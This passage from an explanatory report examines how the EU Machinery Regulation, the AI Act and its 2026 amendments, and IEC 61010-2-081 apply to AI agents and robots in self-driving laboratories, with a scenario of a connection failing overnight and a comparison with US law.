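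But to meet the definition, the component must also be placed on the market independently of the machine, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The answer therefore depends on who supplies the file and what it protects.

| The file | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer builds it into its own robot | No, but it is part of the robot's own assessment |
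| A company supplies it separately, to protect people | Probably |
| A company supplies it separately, to protect samples | No, if its failure cannot hurt anyone |
| A laboratory writes it for its own robot | No, but the laboratory may have modified the machine substantially |

The rules can apply to a free file if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but they probably do not apply to one shared by an unpaid hobbyist. A file may also fall outside the definition if the arm has its own reliable speed limit, because the arm then cannot move dangerously fast even if the file fails.

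TNW adds that manufacturers can no longer certify high-risk categories themselves. This is less of a concern for a simple list of fixed limits, because the limits do not evolve, even if an AI model helped to write them. That could change if the limits worked only because an AI model read the file and complied. The model would then be part of the safety function, and its supplier would struggle to show that the function was reliable.

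### Halting in a safe state under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on high-risk systems. Article 14 requires their designers to make human oversight possible, including by letting people interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits a laboratory better than a duty to switch the system off would, but the article does not define a safe state.

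Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Designers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article allows a fail-safe plan but does not require one.

The July 2026 amendments changed when and how both articles apply, but not their wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

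| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date.

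Articles 14 and 15 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Union has instead told the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing rules but have no specific duty to let people halt an AI system in a safe state.

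### Whether a laboratory controller is high-risk

The AI Act does not list running a laboratory as a high-risk use. A controller can still be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one.

In 2026 the European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules by calling a safety system a convenience. An agent that orders a heater to warm a flask is not a safety component if an independent cut-out prevents overheating, but it probably is one if the agent alone prevents it.

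Most planners in self-driving laboratories are therefore unlikely to be high-risk. The main exceptions are AI systems that protect people and some AI systems used in diagnostic laboratories, where separate EU rules on medical tests apply.

The AI Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An agent that a university builds to run its own chemistry experiments should qualify. A general-purpose model such as Claude does not, because its developer also sells it for many other uses. It is less clear whether a research agent built on such a model qualifies. An agent that also ran a company's production line would lose the exemption.

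The AI Act's exemption differs from the Machinery Regulation's, which covers temporary use of a specially built machine. A university's agent could easily be exempt from the AI Act while its robot is fully subject to the Machinery Regulation.

### One night with the operator offline

Suppose a laboratory buys a wheeled robot and a liquid handler in 2027 and connects both to an AI agent running in the cloud. At 2 am the robot is carrying an open plate to the liquid handler, and the operator is asleep with their phone off.

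If all the connections are working, the robot may keep operating even when the supervisor is inactive, because its supervisory function is still active. The robot must be able to send an alert if something dangerous happens, but the law does not specify what it should do if nobody answers.

If the robot needs a supervisory function, it must stop operating when the supervisory link fails. It must not drop the plate. No such rule applies to the liquid handler, which may continue even if the plate it needs is stranded in the corridor. By putting both machines under a single agent, the laboratory has probably made them legally one machine, so its own risk assessment should have covered this situation.

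In a third case, the agent loses its connection while the supervisory link stays up. The robot's brakes and obstacle sensors must still work without the agent. Both machines may finish their current step, hold or stop, as long as nobody is in danger.

| Question | What the law settles | What it leaves to the manufacturer or laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen when a connection fails? | People must not be in danger | Whether to stop, hold or finish |
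| What if the supervisor does not answer? | A mobile robot may need an active link | How long to wait, and what to do next |
| What should an emergency stop switch off? | It must not create new risks | Which pumps and fans keep running |
| Who may change the limits? | Nobody, if the change could be dangerous | The right limits for each experiment |
| What happens to the plate? | It must not fall or hurt anyone | Whether it stays cold, and whether the result is usable |

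The AI Act would probably add no requirements in this case, because the agent only schedules the work, other devices protect people, and the laboratory may qualify for the research exemption.

### The standard for laboratory equipment, and US law

A more specialised standard, IEC 61010-2-081, applies to the liquid handler. Published by the IEC (2019), which sets international electrical standards, it covers automatic and semi-automatic laboratory equipment that measures or modifies samples and carries out all or part of the process without manual work. It also covers equipment that forms part of a larger system, so a liquid handler is still covered when it joins an automated laboratory. Europe adopted the standard in 2020, according to IEC (2020).

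IEC 61010-2-081 supplements the general standard IEC 61010-1, under which testers introduce one fault at a time, such as a blocked fan or a failed heater control, and check that the equipment stays safe. This works well for testing a single instrument, but is less useful for an event like the flood at Crosby, which disabled several safeguards together, or for an agent that sends a series of valid but unwise commands. The standard is voluntary, although manufacturers often use standards to show that they have met legal requirements.

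The United States has no close federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, mainly places duties on employers and does not require manufacturers to certify every machine before selling it. Its general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance apply to laboratory robots, and employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. US testing organisations certify laboratory equipment to a national version of the IEC standard. But no general federal rule requires a robot to stay safe when its network connection fails, or an autonomous robot to stop when it loses its supervisory link.
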